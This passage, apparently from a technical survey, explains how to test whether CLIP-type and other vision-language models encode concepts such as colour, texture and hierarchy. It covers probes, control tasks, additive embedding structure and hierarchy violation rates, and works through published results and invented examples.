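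### Checking a group test

Cai and colleagues used bare concept names and one fixed list per group. A tester could first repeat the test with several wordings to check whether the gap between groups such as animals and textures depends on these choices. "Matte", "a matte surface" and "a photo of something matte" should all give similar scores if the result reflects the texture. The tester should choose the wordings in advance, or on separate images, and report the full range of scores. Picking the best of 20 wordings on the test images would inflate the score, especially for groups with few photographs.

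Changing the labels takes almost no extra computing. Once the tester has stored the similarity of every image to each of ten labels, the same numbers give the result for any of the 1,013 possible lists of two or more. A simple summary is the accuracy for each pair of labels. With $s_{ia}$ for the similarity of image $i$ to label $a$, and $n_a$ for the number of images whose reference label is $a$, the share of these images that CLIP places closer to $a$ than to $b$ is

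$$
A_{ab}=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\mathbf{1}[s_{ia}>s_{ib}]
$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. This number doesn't depend on which other labels are on the list. Averaged over both directions of a pair, it has a chance level of 50% for every group, whether the group has eight labels or ten. It won't correct for labels that overlap in meaning, but it will show which pairs are responsible for a low group score. To test the effect of an added label, such as "person" in a group of stereotypes, the tester needs only one new text embedding.

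Tests of attributes need further controls. If the prompts contain the object's name, the tester should repeat the test once without the name and once with the attributes shuffled between objects. If shuffling doesn't lower the score, the score comes from the name. If the prompts contain no name, CLIP may still predict the attribute from the kind of object in the picture, so the test set should include objects of the same kind with and without the attribute, such as yellow and green bananas. For colours, it should also include pictures with a second object in another colour, and white, grey and black objects on coloured backgrounds.

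## Can a trained probe find a concept that the zero-shot test misses?

OpenCLIP did poorly on textures in the zero-shot test, but its image embeddings may still contain information about texture. A fault in either encoder, or in how their embeddings align, lowers the zero-shot score. If a trained probe, which doesn't use the label's words, can tell matte surfaces from glossy ones, the image embeddings contain that information and the zero-shot test missed it.

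### Why a zero-shot score can be low

The image encoder may discard the difference between matte and glossy surfaces, in which case no method can recover it from the embedding. The text encoder may give the words "matte" and "glossy" nearly the same embedding. Or both encoders may separate the two textures, but along different directions.

An invented example in three dimensions shows how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose matte photographs have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and glossy ones (0.8, −0.6, 0), while the word "matte" has (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "glossy" has (0.8, 0, −0.6). Every photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.64 to both words, so the zero-shot test does no better than chance. A probe that uses the second number labels every photograph correctly, and the third number separates the two words just as well.

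A probe on image embeddings can show whether the information is missing from the images. A second probe, fitted to caption embeddings, is needed to tell the other two causes apart.

| Cause of the low score | Probe on image embeddings | Probe on caption embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The image embedding lacks the information | Near chance | High or low |
| The text encoder does not separate the labels | High | Near chance |
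| The encoders separate the labels in different ways | High | High |

The caption probe has the easier task, because the captions contain the labels. It can succeed by detecting the word "matte", even if the text encoder represents nothing about how matte things look. The causes can also occur together, and a probe can fail for other reasons, such as too few training images.

### Which colour belongs to which object

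The best evidence of a mismatch between CLIP's encoders comes from scenes with two objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, describe a test in which CLIP is given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle and has to choose between a correct caption and one that swaps the colours. Both captions contain the same words, so if a text embedding were the sum of one vector per word, the captions would have the same embedding and CLIP would be right half the time. The researchers confirmed earlier findings that CLIP treats the concepts as an unordered collection when it compares images with texts. But a probe can recover which colour belongs to which object from the image embeddings alone or the text embeddings alone.

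In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) measured this with rendered scenes and matching captions. They fitted one linear probe per concept group, such as colour or shape, and another for whole objects, with a separate output for every combination, such as "red cube". A scene counted as correct only if everything present in it scored higher than everything absent. They also fitted the probes to untrained encoders with random weights.

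| Embeddings | Concept probes | Object probe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 94% | 96% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained encoder, images | 76% | 71% |
| Untrained encoder, captions | 94% | 60% |

CLIP's image and caption embeddings both contain nearly all the information about which colour goes with which object. Its failure to match images with the right captions must therefore come mainly from the two encoders representing that information differently.

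An encoder with random weights still preserves much of the information in an image, so a probe can identify most of the objects even though the encoder has learned nothing. Comparing CLIP's 96% with the untrained encoders' 71% is therefore a better way to judge what its training achieved than comparing it with chance.

Uselis and colleagues also ran a search that needs no fitted classifier. They computed an average embedding for each object, added the averages for two objects to predict the embedding of a scene that contains both, and looked for the real scene whose embedding was closest to the prediction. On scenes with two coloured animals, the search found the right scene 93% of the time for CLIP's image encoder and 25% for an untrained one. Probes on the same predicted embeddings scored 98% for CLIP and 90% for the untrained encoder, a much smaller difference. The search compares images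 only with images, so it doesn't measure how well they match texts.

Another of their experiments shows that information can be present even if a linear probe for it fails. They subtracted the average contribution of each colour and each shape or species from CLIP's image embeddings and fitted new probes to what remained. The concept probes fell from 94% to 5%, but the object probe still reached 85%. Identifying an object as a red cube also identifies its colour, so the colours were still recoverable in most scenes, though not with a linear colour probe.

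To find out why the encoders don't match, the researchers trained a small network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its contents, then tested it on scenes containing only new combinations. Once the training scenes covered more than 30% of the combinations, probes recovered the right individual concepts from the predicted embeddings over 80% of the time. For CLIP's image encoder, the probes recovered the right combinations at most 20% of the time. The researchers infer that CLIP has no simple rule for combining a colour with a shape, and that its two encoders therefore fail to agree on combinations that were not in the training data. This evidence is indirect, because another kind of predictor might find a rule that theirs missed, although two other standard methods gave similar results.

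Kang and colleagues' proof suggested that the weakness comes from the design of CLIP-type models. But Uselis and colleagues trained models with the same two-encoder design on artificial scenes, and these models matched new combinations almost perfectly. They needed to train on about half of the possible objects when there were 400, and on 30% to 40% when there were 125,000. The main experiments used sequences of symbols instead of pictures, so they show that the design permits the ability, but not how much training on web images would produce it.

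CLIP usually recognises the separate colours and shapes in such scenes but fails on their combinations. A texture label such as "matte" is a single concept, so these results don't explain OpenCLIP's low texture score.

### Probes and answers about road scenes

Vision-language models that answer questions in words can also fail to use information that a probe finds. The probe plays the same role as it does with CLIP-type models, but these models don't compare an image with label embeddings, so their failures aren't direct evidence of failures in a CLIP-type model.

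*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tests six small models, two of them versions of the same model. The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on, so a probe can't use the road or the weather as a clue. For most questions, the training images came from eight simulated towns and the test images from another. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one model, InternVL3.5, and of linear probes fitted to its activations. The objects are 5 metres away, except in the question about the side of the road, where they are 10 metres away.

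| Question | Model's answers | Probe at the end of the image encoder | Probe at the end of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 87.0 | 98.1 | 94.8 |
| How many traffic barrels are there, from none to four? | 74.2 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 50.0 | 53.9 | 99.9 |
| On which side of the road is the pedestrian? | 98.0 | 72.6 | 97.9 |
| In which direction is the pedestrian walking? | 53.0 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
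| In which direction is the bicycle moving? | 50.0 | 70.1 | 79.0 |

InternVL3.5 scored 50.0% on the blinkers, which it could have done by giving the same answer every time, yet a probe on its last layer was almost always right. The researchers call this a cognitive failure, meaning that the information reaches the last layer but the model doesn't turn it into the right word. They call it a perceptual failure if a linear probe can't find the information there either. The pedestrian's walking direction comes closest to a perceptual failure, with last-layer probes scoring between 60.5% and 66.7% across the six models. With 100 test images, the 95% interval for InternVL3.5's 63.0% runs from about 53% to 72%, so the last layer may contain some information about direction, but not much that a linear probe can use.

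The questions have different numbers of possible answers, so the researchers corrected the accuracy $a$ for the chance level $c$ when comparing probes:

$$
a'=\frac{a-c}{1-c}
$$

After correcting for chance, the last-layer probe's 79.0% accuracy for the bicycle becomes 0.58, because guessing between two directions is right half the time. The image-encoder probe's 73.8% for the barrels becomes 0.67, because guessing among five counts is right only 20% of the time. The barrel result is therefore better relative to chance, even though its raw accuracy is lower. The same correction can be used to compare concept groups with two labels and groups with ten.

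The blinkers score low at the end of the image encoder partly because of how the researchers prepared the probe's input. This kind of encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image, and the researchers averaged these vectors, which discards their positions. When they averaged the vectors from the left and right parts of the image separately, the corrected accuracy within the image encoder of another model, Ovis2.5, rose from near zero to about 0.85. A tester who averages all the patch vectors together could therefore wrongly conclude that an encoder has lost the information about position.

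Some of the wrong answers may come from the choice of output words. A model can divide its probability among several words with almost the same meaning, so that none scores higher than the wrong answer. The researchers fitted a classifier to the models' scores for all the words and word fragments in their vocabularies. In many cases the classifier closed most of the gap, but in others it didn't help at all. It often relied on variants of the expected answer, such as several forms of "none". But it also used a Chinese phrase meaning "deputy director", which suggests that it picked up some accidental patterns in the small training set.

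To check that the probes had not just learned how the simulator draws pedestrians, Theodoridis and colleagues tested them on real street photographs. The probes that detected whether a pedestrian was present were right on 82% to 98% of 168 photographs, depending on the model. Those that counted pedestrians were right on 62% to 90% of 52 photographs. The researchers had no matching photographs for the blinkers, so the blinker result rests on simulated images alone.

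### A probe with too few examples

A model can also answer correctly where a probe fails. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville and colleagues fitted linear probes with only 16 labelled images for each of four labels per group. The probes worked on visual tokens, the vectors that the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B passes to its language model. For colour, the probe was right 55.0% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 90.0% of the time. The visual tokens almost certainly contained colour information that the probe missed. The question named the object, so the model could sometimes have guessed a typical colour, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

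The researchers' explanation is that a probe trained on few examples relies on the most prominent information in the visual tokens, which is the kind of object shown. For instance, if 12 of the 16 green things in the training set were plants, the probe could learn to recognise plants and then fail on a green car.

Their alternative uses the language model itself as the classifier and needs no labelled images. They ask the model a question, such as which word best describes the object's colour, and calculate how small changes in the visual tokens would change its output. The result is a matrix $J$ that approximates the language model by a linear function. The score of a word $t$ is

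$$
z_t=w_t\cdot J(v-v_0)
$$

where $v$ is the average of the object's visual tokens, $v_0$ is the average over the images used to calculate $J$, and $w_t$ is the vector with which the model scores the word $t$ as its next word. Every word in the vocabulary has such a vector, so the method can detect a colour that none of those images showed. A trained probe can only choose among its training labels. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with 16 images per label for both methods.

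| Method | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe, four labels | 55.0 | 63.6 | 51.9 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, same four labels | 72.5 | 78.9 | 65.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| Model's answers, same four labels | 90.0 | 89.5 | 74.2 | 90.2 | 82.3 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, other labels | 51.2 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 24.3 |
| Model's answers, other labels | 72.1 | 77.4 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 28.5 |

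The trained probe beat the model only for object names. It may have learned which names the annotators preferred, information that was not available to the model.

Decoder-as-a-Probe is meant to imitate the model, so it is a poor way to find information that the model never uses. It also imitates the model imperfectly. Given only the four training colours to choose from, its answer matched the model's 73.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the trained probe. When it could choose among the 200 words that best suited the question, its answers about attributes matched about a third of the time, although many of the others were close to the model's. A CLIP-type model has no language model to imitate, so a tester who gets a low score from a small probe has to collect more labelled images and see whether the score rises.

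### Shuffled labels in VLM-Lens

High probe scores need checking too, because a probe trained on labelled examples may learn something other than the concept. Sheta and colleagues compared their CLEVR probes with control probes trained on shuffled labels. They used their toolkit, VLM-Lens, to extract activations from the middle and last layers of eight vision-language models.

The colour probes beat the controls significantly in both layers of every model. The probes for one of the Qwen models and for MiniCPM-o were almost perfect on many of the groups, particularly in the last layer. The probes for LLaVA-1.5 did only slightly better than the controls, although most of the differences were statistically significant. Even a very small difference can be significant if the test set is large enough, so the size of the difference is a better guide to how well a model encodes a group.

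The probes' input included the question as well as the image. One question asks what a large object is made of, identifying it only as the same colour as a small metal cylinder. To answer, the model first has to find the right object. A high score in the last layer may therefore mean that the model has already worked out the answer, rather than that the image encoder has represented the material of every object. The wording of a question could also reveal part of the answer. Fitting a probe to the questions without the images would detect this. Comparing the original probe with shuffled labels would not, because shuffling also breaks the link between question and answer.

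Shuffling has another weakness as a control. If every example gets its own random label, the training set can't help predict the test labels, however much the probe memorises. The control probe will therefore score close to chance, or to the share of the most common label, on new examples. Beating that score shows that the real labels can be predicted from the input, but not that the probe uses the concept to predict them.

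### Control tasks and selectivity

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter comparison for language models, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) also uses. Suppose a probe has to label words by part of speech. In the control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "house" might always count as a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task, both measured on held-out examples.

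The same method works for images if the same objects appear in many of them. For example, a tester might have 50 photographs of each of 40 toys, ten each of wood, metal, plastic and cloth. The tester trains a probe on half of each toy's photographs and tests it on the other half. For the control task, the tester gives each toy a random material label that stays the same in all its photographs. The invented results below are for two kinds of probe.

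| Probe | Real materials | Random material per toy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| Linear probe | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

The network has the higher accuracy, but it does almost as well on the random materials, so it could be recognising each toy and recalling its label. The linear probe's 90% is better evidence that the embedding represents materials. If the tester had shuffled the labels separately for each photograph, both control scores would have been about 25%, and the network would have looked like the better probe because it would have beaten its control score by 71 points, compared with 65 for the linear probe.

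Wang and colleagues give the random labels the same frequencies as the real ones, so that differences in label frequency can't affect selectivity. They also train the probes with three random seeds and average the scores. Averaging matters more for a small set of images, where one random assignment could resemble the real labels by chance.

Low selectivity means that the probe could have got its score without using the concept, though the embedding may still encode it. The tester can get a clearer answer by keeping all the photographs of each toy in the same set, either training or test. Memorizing the labels of particular toys then doesn't help, so a probe that still identifies the materials must be using something that different toys have in common.

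### Controls for concept groups

A probe may separate the toys by something other than their material. If the photographer placed most of the wooden toys on grass and most of the metal ones on a table, the probe could do well by recognising the grass. Selectivity would not expose this, because the probe can't predict randomly assigned materials from the background and would still score low on the control task.

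Swapping backgrounds between labels can show whether the probe relies on the background. The tester cuts out the wooden toys and pastes them onto the tables from the metal toys' photos, then pastes the metal toys onto the wooden toys' backgrounds. If a probe with only these two labels was right 90% of the time before the swap, its accuracy should fall to about 10% if it relies entirely on the background, and hardly change if it relies on the material. Pasting can leave visible edges that lower accuracy in either case, so the tester should also paste some wooden toys onto the backgrounds of other wooden toys. Any drop in accuracy on those images comes from the pasting.

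For attributes such as colour, the object itself can be the misleading cue. The tester can check this by leaving some combinations of colour and object out of the probe's training data. In the following design, the training data includes every colour and every vehicle but leaves out one colour for each vehicle.

| | Car | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | test |
| Blue | test | training | training |
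| Green | training | test | training |

A probe that recognises colours should label the red bicycle correctly, but one that recognises only the vehicle will get it wrong because it has learned that bicycles are blue or green. Its accuracy on the test combinations would be 0%, below the chance level of 33%. An ordinary random split would put all nine combinations in both the training and test sets, so it would not separate the two probes as clearly.

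Random regroupings are useful when a probe has to sort several concepts into broader classes. A probe might, for example, divide Cai and colleagues' ten animals into five that people keep as pets and five that they don't. If each animal's embeddings form a tight cluster, a linear probe in a space of several hundred dimensions can usually separate any five clusters from the other five. There are 126 ways to divide ten animals into two sets of five, and the probe may do equally well on all of them. If it does, its success on the pets shows only that the embedding distinguishes the ten animals. Comparing the pet grouping with random ones applies Hewitt and Liang's control task to kinds of animal instead of words.

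To test whether the embedding represents something that pets share, the tester can leave one pet and one non-pet out of the training images and then use the probe to classify them. Repeating this for the random divisions gives the baseline, because an animal's random class is unrelated to the classes of the animals that resemble it. The regrouping should stay within one concept group so that the classes remain mutually exclusive.

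## Do the concepts of a group form a structure inside the model?

A probe can separate pets from other animals even if the embedding represents nothing that pets have in common. Similarly, a high score on ten colours shows that the model distinguishes the colours, but not that it represents them as values of one property. The stronger claim is that the model represents the groups as well as the individual concepts. Colour would then have its own subspace, a set of directions in the embedding that only colour affects, and each colour would have its own direction within it. Changing a car from red to blue would shift the embedding in the same way as changing a house from red to blue, without affecting the part that represents the object.

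### Embeddings as sums

Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, turn this idea into an additive model. They embed a text for every combination of colour $c$ and object $o$ and approximate each embedding by a sum:

$$
u_{c,o}\approx u_0+u_c+u_o
$$

Here $u_0$ is the average embedding over all combinations. The vector for red is the average embedding of all texts that contain "red", minus $u_0$, so the vectors of each group add up to zero. The researchers prove that these averages give the smallest possible squared error for a model of this form. The vector for red differs from CLIP's embedding of the word "red" because it depends on which other colours and objects are in the set.

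In the invented example below, each embedding has two numbers.

| Text | Embedding | Sum from the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| red car | (6, 4) | (5.5, 4) |
| blue car | (2, 4) | (2.5, 4) |
| red house | (4, 0) | (4.5, 0) |
| blue house | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

The average $u_0$ is (3.5, 2). The vectors are (1.5, 0) for red, (−1.5, 0) for blue, (0.5, 2) for car and (−0.5, −2) for house. The red and blue cars differ by 4 in the first number, but the houses differ by only 2. The model has to use the same colour difference for both, so it uses their average, 3, and misses every embedding by 0.5. It would fit exactly if the two differences were equal.

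Trager and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.053 for CLIP's embeddings of black and green cars and bikes. With two colours and two objects, the model is off by the same distance for all four embeddings. Here that distance is 0.23, and the embeddings have length 1. The squared error rose to 0.225 when they replaced "car" and "bike" with "friday" and "day", because the meaning of "black friday" isn't a combination of the meanings of its two words.

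However, such small sets are weak evidence. Four unrelated random vectors have three independent differences, and the additive model can fit two of them, so it explains two thirds of the variation on average. Larger sets are a better test. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 objects, and the model would explain only about 1% of the variation in that many unrelated vectors. UT Zappos combines 16 attributes with 12 types of shoe, for which the model would explain about 14%. The table gives the results for CLIP's text encoder and an untrained one.

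| Text encoder | Dataset | Average squared error | Average squared distance between two embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | MIT-States | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | UT Zappos | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| untrained | MIT-States | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| untrained | UT Zappos | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The variance of a set of embeddings is about half the average squared distance between two of them, so the additive model explains about 41% of the variance for CLIP on MIT-States and 45% on UT Zappos, far more than chance. Trager and colleagues conclude from the untrained encoder's small errors that its embeddings are already additive, but those embeddings also lie much closer together. On MIT-States, the additive model explains only about 20% of their variance, though this figure is rough because of rounding. The last row can't be right as described, because the error of the best additive model can't exceed the variance,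 which would be 0.07.

The untrained encoder can be partly additive because the texts share words. "Rome under the rain" and "Rome under the moon" begin with the same words, as do the matching texts about Paris. In plots of the embeddings, such sets formed regular shapes both before and after training. Pairs such as Rome and Italy or Paris and France share no words, and formed a regular shape only after training. Captions generated from a template can therefore show some additive structure for any list of adjectives. MIT-States puts all its adjectives in one group, although several can apply to the same object, so a good fit doesn't show that the labels exclude one another.

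The sums are still useful for classification. Trager and colleagues replaced the 28,175 text embeddings for MIT-States with sums of 360 vectors, one for each adjective and object. Accuracy on the combination rose from 7.7% to 11.5%, compared with 10.0% for embeddings of the separate words. On UT Zappos, the sums lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. In theory, if the sums matched the text embeddings exactly, colour and object would be independent in the probabilities the model gives to texts for any given image. The colour the model rates most likely for a picture would then not depend on which object the prompt names, but with the purple lemons it clearly does.

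### Angles between labels

The weights of a softmax probe look like an obvious place to find a direction for each label, because the probe has one weight vector $w_j$ per label. But its predictions don't determine these vectors. Adding the same vector $a$ to all of them gives

$$
\frac{e^{(w_j+a)\cdot z+b_j}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+a)\cdot z+b_k}}
=\frac{e^{a\cdot z}\,e^{w_j\cdot z+b_j}}{e^{a\cdot z}\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z+b_k}}
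=p_j
$$

The extra factor cancels, so every image keeps its probabilities, but the angles between the weights can change completely. Suppose a probe has the weights (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue, which are at right angles. Adding (10, 10) to both raises their cosine similarity to 0.995, while subtracting their average instead lowers it to −1. All three probes make the same predictions, so none of these angles shows how the model relates red to blue.

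The usual convention is to subtract the average, so that the weights add up to zero. A probe with the standard penalty on squared weights does this automatically, because the centred version has the smallest weights of all the equivalent ones. Suppose the labels are also symmetric, so that every weight vector has length $r$ and every pair has the same dot product $q$. Since the sum of all the weights is zero, its dot product with $w_1$ is zero too:

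$$
w_1\cdot\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j=r^2+(K-1)q=0
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{q}{r^2}=-\frac{1}{K-1}
$$

The cosine similarity is −1 for two labels, −0.5 for three and −0.11 for ten. This arrangement is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three labels and a tetrahedron for four. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier mathematical results that this arrangement is best for a classifier with mutually exclusive classes. A probe may therefore have this arrangement only because the researcher fitted it to exclusive labels.

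Labels don't have to be related to form a simplex. Ten random vectors of equal length in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, and subtracting their average brings the cosine similarity of every pair close to −0.11. Ten words picked at random from a dictionary could therefore form as regular a simplex as ten colours. Deviations from the simplex are more informative. If the average image embeddings for red and orange are much closer than those for red and blue, the mutual exclusivity of the labels can't explain the difference, though the colours of the photographs might.

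### Groups at right angles

There is a theoretical reason to expect real structure in a model that recognises familiar concepts in new combinations, which is called compositional generalisation. Uselis and colleagues consider linear classifiers that predict one label per concept group from a fixed image embedding. They set three conditions: the classifiers must be able to represent every combination of labels, they must classify all combinations correctly after training on some of them, and their probabilities must stay the same if they are trained on a different permitted set of combinations.

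Under these conditions, the researchers prove that each embedding is exactly a sum of one vector per group, and that changes in one group are at right angles to changes in another. For example, red minus blue must be at right angles to circle minus square, but the proof does not determine the angle between red and blue. The proof assumes two labels per group and training by gradient descent on a standard classification loss. Each training set must contain either just over half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus, for each group, one variant that differs only in that group.

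An invented example shows why the right angles matter. Let the embedding be (0, 0) for a red circle, (1, 0) for a blue circle, (0.5, 1) for a red square and (1.5, 1) for a blue square. Each embedding is exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, but changing a circle to a square also shifts the first number, which distinguishes the colours. Gradient descent on this kind of loss approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two colours. If the training set lacks the blue square, this boundary puts all four embeddings on the correct side. If it lacks the blue circle, the boundary is a vertical line at 1, and the blue circle lies exactly on it. Moving the squares to (0, 1) and (1, 1) makes the change in shape perpendicular to the change in colour. Every training set of three then gives the same boundary, a vertical line at 0.5.

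The theory requires the embedding to have at least as many dimensions as there are groups, however many labels each group has, so each label doesn't need its own direction. For example, ten sizes could lie along a single line, with a linear classifier assigning a stretch of the line to each size. A model could therefore generalise perfectly with only one direction for a whole group, which contradicts part of the strong reading. In the models the researchers tested, two to four directions captured most of the variation for ordered properties such as size, while unordered groups needed more.

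Those models came from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. The image sets included dSprites, whose simple drawings vary in shape, colour, size, orientation and position. The researchers kept only the part of the embedding that their probes used, rescaled it to keep a few directions from dominating, and measured how much of the variation the sums explained. The share was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions from different groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. Directions within a group averaged 0.53 to 0.55.

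They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models whose embeddings were closer to sums generally did better. This agrees with the theory but doesn't prove that additivity causes generalisation, because something else might improve both. DINO learns from images without captions, so captions can't be the only source of the structure.

Near right angles alone are poor evidence that a group is real, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The additive fit is a better test. Suppose a researcher invents a group with two labels, A for red circles and blue squares, and B for blue circles and red squares. Each image gets exactly one label, but if the embedding is an exact sum of colour and shape, A and B have the same average, so the invented group explains none of the variation. The researcher could invent many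 such groups from the same images and check whether the original groups explain more.

### Dogs, labradors and animals

The labels of a single group can also have structure among themselves. Nguyen and colleagues test whether CLIP's embeddings follow a hierarchy in which a labrador is a dog and a dog is an animal. Their criterion is that a concept should be closer to everything below it in the hierarchy than to anything on another branch. "Dog" should be closer to "labrador" and "corgi" than to "cat". For a concept $u$ with embedding $h_u$, the violation rate is

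$$
V(u)=\frac{\#\{w\in O(u):\cos(h_u,h_w)\ge s_u\}}{\#O(u)}
$$

where $O(u)$ contains the concepts on other branches and $s_u$ is the similarity between $u$ and the least similar concept below it. If "dog" has a similarity of at least 0.80 to every breed, and three of 100 concepts on other branches reach 0.80 as well, the violation rate is 3%. In practice, the researchers ignored the most distant 5% of the concepts below $u$, so that a few outliers couldn't set the threshold.

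They applied this to ImageNet's photographs and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They represented each concept by the average of its images' embeddings. For comparison, they moved the classes to random places in the same hierarchy. The table gives the average violation rate in per cent.

| Representation of the images | WordNet | Shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
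| Untrained image encoder | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| Random vectors | 76.0 | 76.3 |

CLIP's image embeddings fit WordNet much better than a shuffled version of it. But raw pixels also fit WordNet, so part of the hierarchy comes from how the photographs look. For example, pictures of related animals may have similar backgrounds. Text embeddings had low violation rates only after training.

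Using the same pictures in more than one average could have produced a much better result from noise. If the same pictures of labradors go into the averages for both "labrador" and "dog", the two averages are similar whatever the encoder does. With shared pictures, random vectors had a violation rate of only 1.2%, lower than CLIP's. Shuffling the hierarchy didn't reveal the problem, because the shuffled rate was also 1.2%. For the figures in the table, the researchers therefore split each class in half and compared averages from different halves.

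Captions can explain how the text embeddings acquire the hierarchy. People may caption a photograph of a labrador with "labrador", "dog" or "animal". Contrastive training pulls the text embedding of "dog" towards photographs of all the breeds, and so towards their average. Nguyen and colleagues prove for a simplified model, with fixed images and a freely adjustable vector for each text, that only violations and near-violations among the images can produce violations among the texts. ImageNet's images didn't meet the proof's conditions, so the researchers calculated the best text vectors for these images directly. They then shuffled the captions broader than an individual class among the images and repeated the calculation. Each caption still occurred as often as before, but "dog" might now go with a picture of a truck.

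| Source of the image embeddings | Text violations, matching captions | Text violations, shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 27.1% | 61.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 8.4% | 54.2% |

So the pairing of words with pictures matters, not only how often each word occurs. Caption coverage, which Cai and colleagues measured, would be the same in both columns. The researchers also trained both encoders of a CLIP model from scratch on ImageNet. Violations among the texts were lowest when captions named either the class or a broader category containing it, higher when they named only the class, and remained high when captions were shuffled. All these captions came from WordNet, so the experiment shows that training can transfer a hierarchy from captions to text embeddings, but it doesn't show how much of WordNet's hierarchy ordinary web captions contain.

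The simplified model also predicts that two concepts will have identical text vectors if neither ever appears in a caption. A real text encoder can still give "matte" and "glossy" different embeddings, because it processes their letters and has learned from similar words, but the images would not have trained it to separate them in the right way.

A low violation rate doesn't show that the model organizes concepts the way WordNet does. A hierarchy that sorted animals by habitat might also have a lower violation rate than its shuffled versions, since fish and whales often appear against water. To find out which hierarchy fits the model better, a tester would have to compare violation rates for versions of the two that have the same shape and contain the same animals.

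### Trees extracted from embeddings

Researchers can build a hierarchy from the embeddings instead of choosing one in advance. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 models in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*. They averaged the embeddings for each class, then repeatedly merged the two most similar classes or clusters until a single tree remained. They named each branching point after the closest concept in WordNet. In one tree of ten everyday classes, built from SigLIP's image embeddings, birds and deer formed a pair named "avifaunal", which describes the birds of a region.

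The method always produces a tree, even from random vectors, so getting a tree is not evidence of a hierarchy in the model. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore compared the trees with SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago, three ontologies that formally describe how concepts relate. Each link in a tree scored up to 1 if the ontology also placed the lower concept under the upper one, and 0 otherwise. A link from "animal" to "canine" could score 1 even though it skips "mammal", but a link from "canine" to "equine" scored 0.

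Models with higher zero-shot accuracy tended to have trees that agreed less with the ontologies (correlations of about −0.45 for SUMO, −0.21 for OpenCyc and −0.29 for Yago). A high group score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model arranges the labels as people do. Image embeddings gave better classification, while text embeddings gave trees that agreed slightly better with the ontologies, by an average of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image and text trees of the same model also differed significantly, which suggests that its two encoders do not share a single internal taxonomy.

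A tree can summarize a model's decisions fairly well for ten classes but poorly for many more. The researchers tested this by classifying images with the trees, starting at the top and repeatedly choosing the closer branch. For ten classes, this was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 86.6% for the ordinary zero-shot test. For ImageNet, it was right only 18% of the time, compared with 67.5%.

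In another experiment, they trained a small network to transform the embeddings so that two classes swapped places in the tree. For one CLIP model, zero-shot accuracy on the ten classes fell from 94.6% to 73.2%. The drop could mean the original arrangement matters for classification, but the transformation may also have damaged the embeddings in other ways. A control would apply an equally large transformation that leaves the tree unchanged.

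If the model doesn't encode a taxonomy, the tree extracted from the model should match that taxonomy no better than a tree of the same shape with randomly placed classes. This comparison is especially important for short lists of classes, because even a random tree will often put two related classes together.

### A test that needs no labels

Another way to avoid imposing a taxonomy is to test whether the embeddings have structure along particular directions. A round, unstructured cloud of points looks the same along any set of axes. If some images contain a concept and others don't, the points may instead form streaks along certain axes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test for this kind of structure. The test first finds the main directions of variation and gives them equal scale, because a cloud can be long in one direction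 without containing separate concepts.

The test then calculates two numbers. One is the average absolute excess kurtosis, which measures how far the values along each axis depart from a bell curve:

$$
\kappa=\frac{E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(X-\mu)^2]\right)^2}-3
$$

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve. It is about 5.1 for an axis that is 1 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest, as an axis might be for one of ten equally common labels. For one of five equally common labels, it is only 0.25, so this measure could miss a clear structure. The other number comes from Varimax, which rotates the axes until each image has large values on as few of them as possible.

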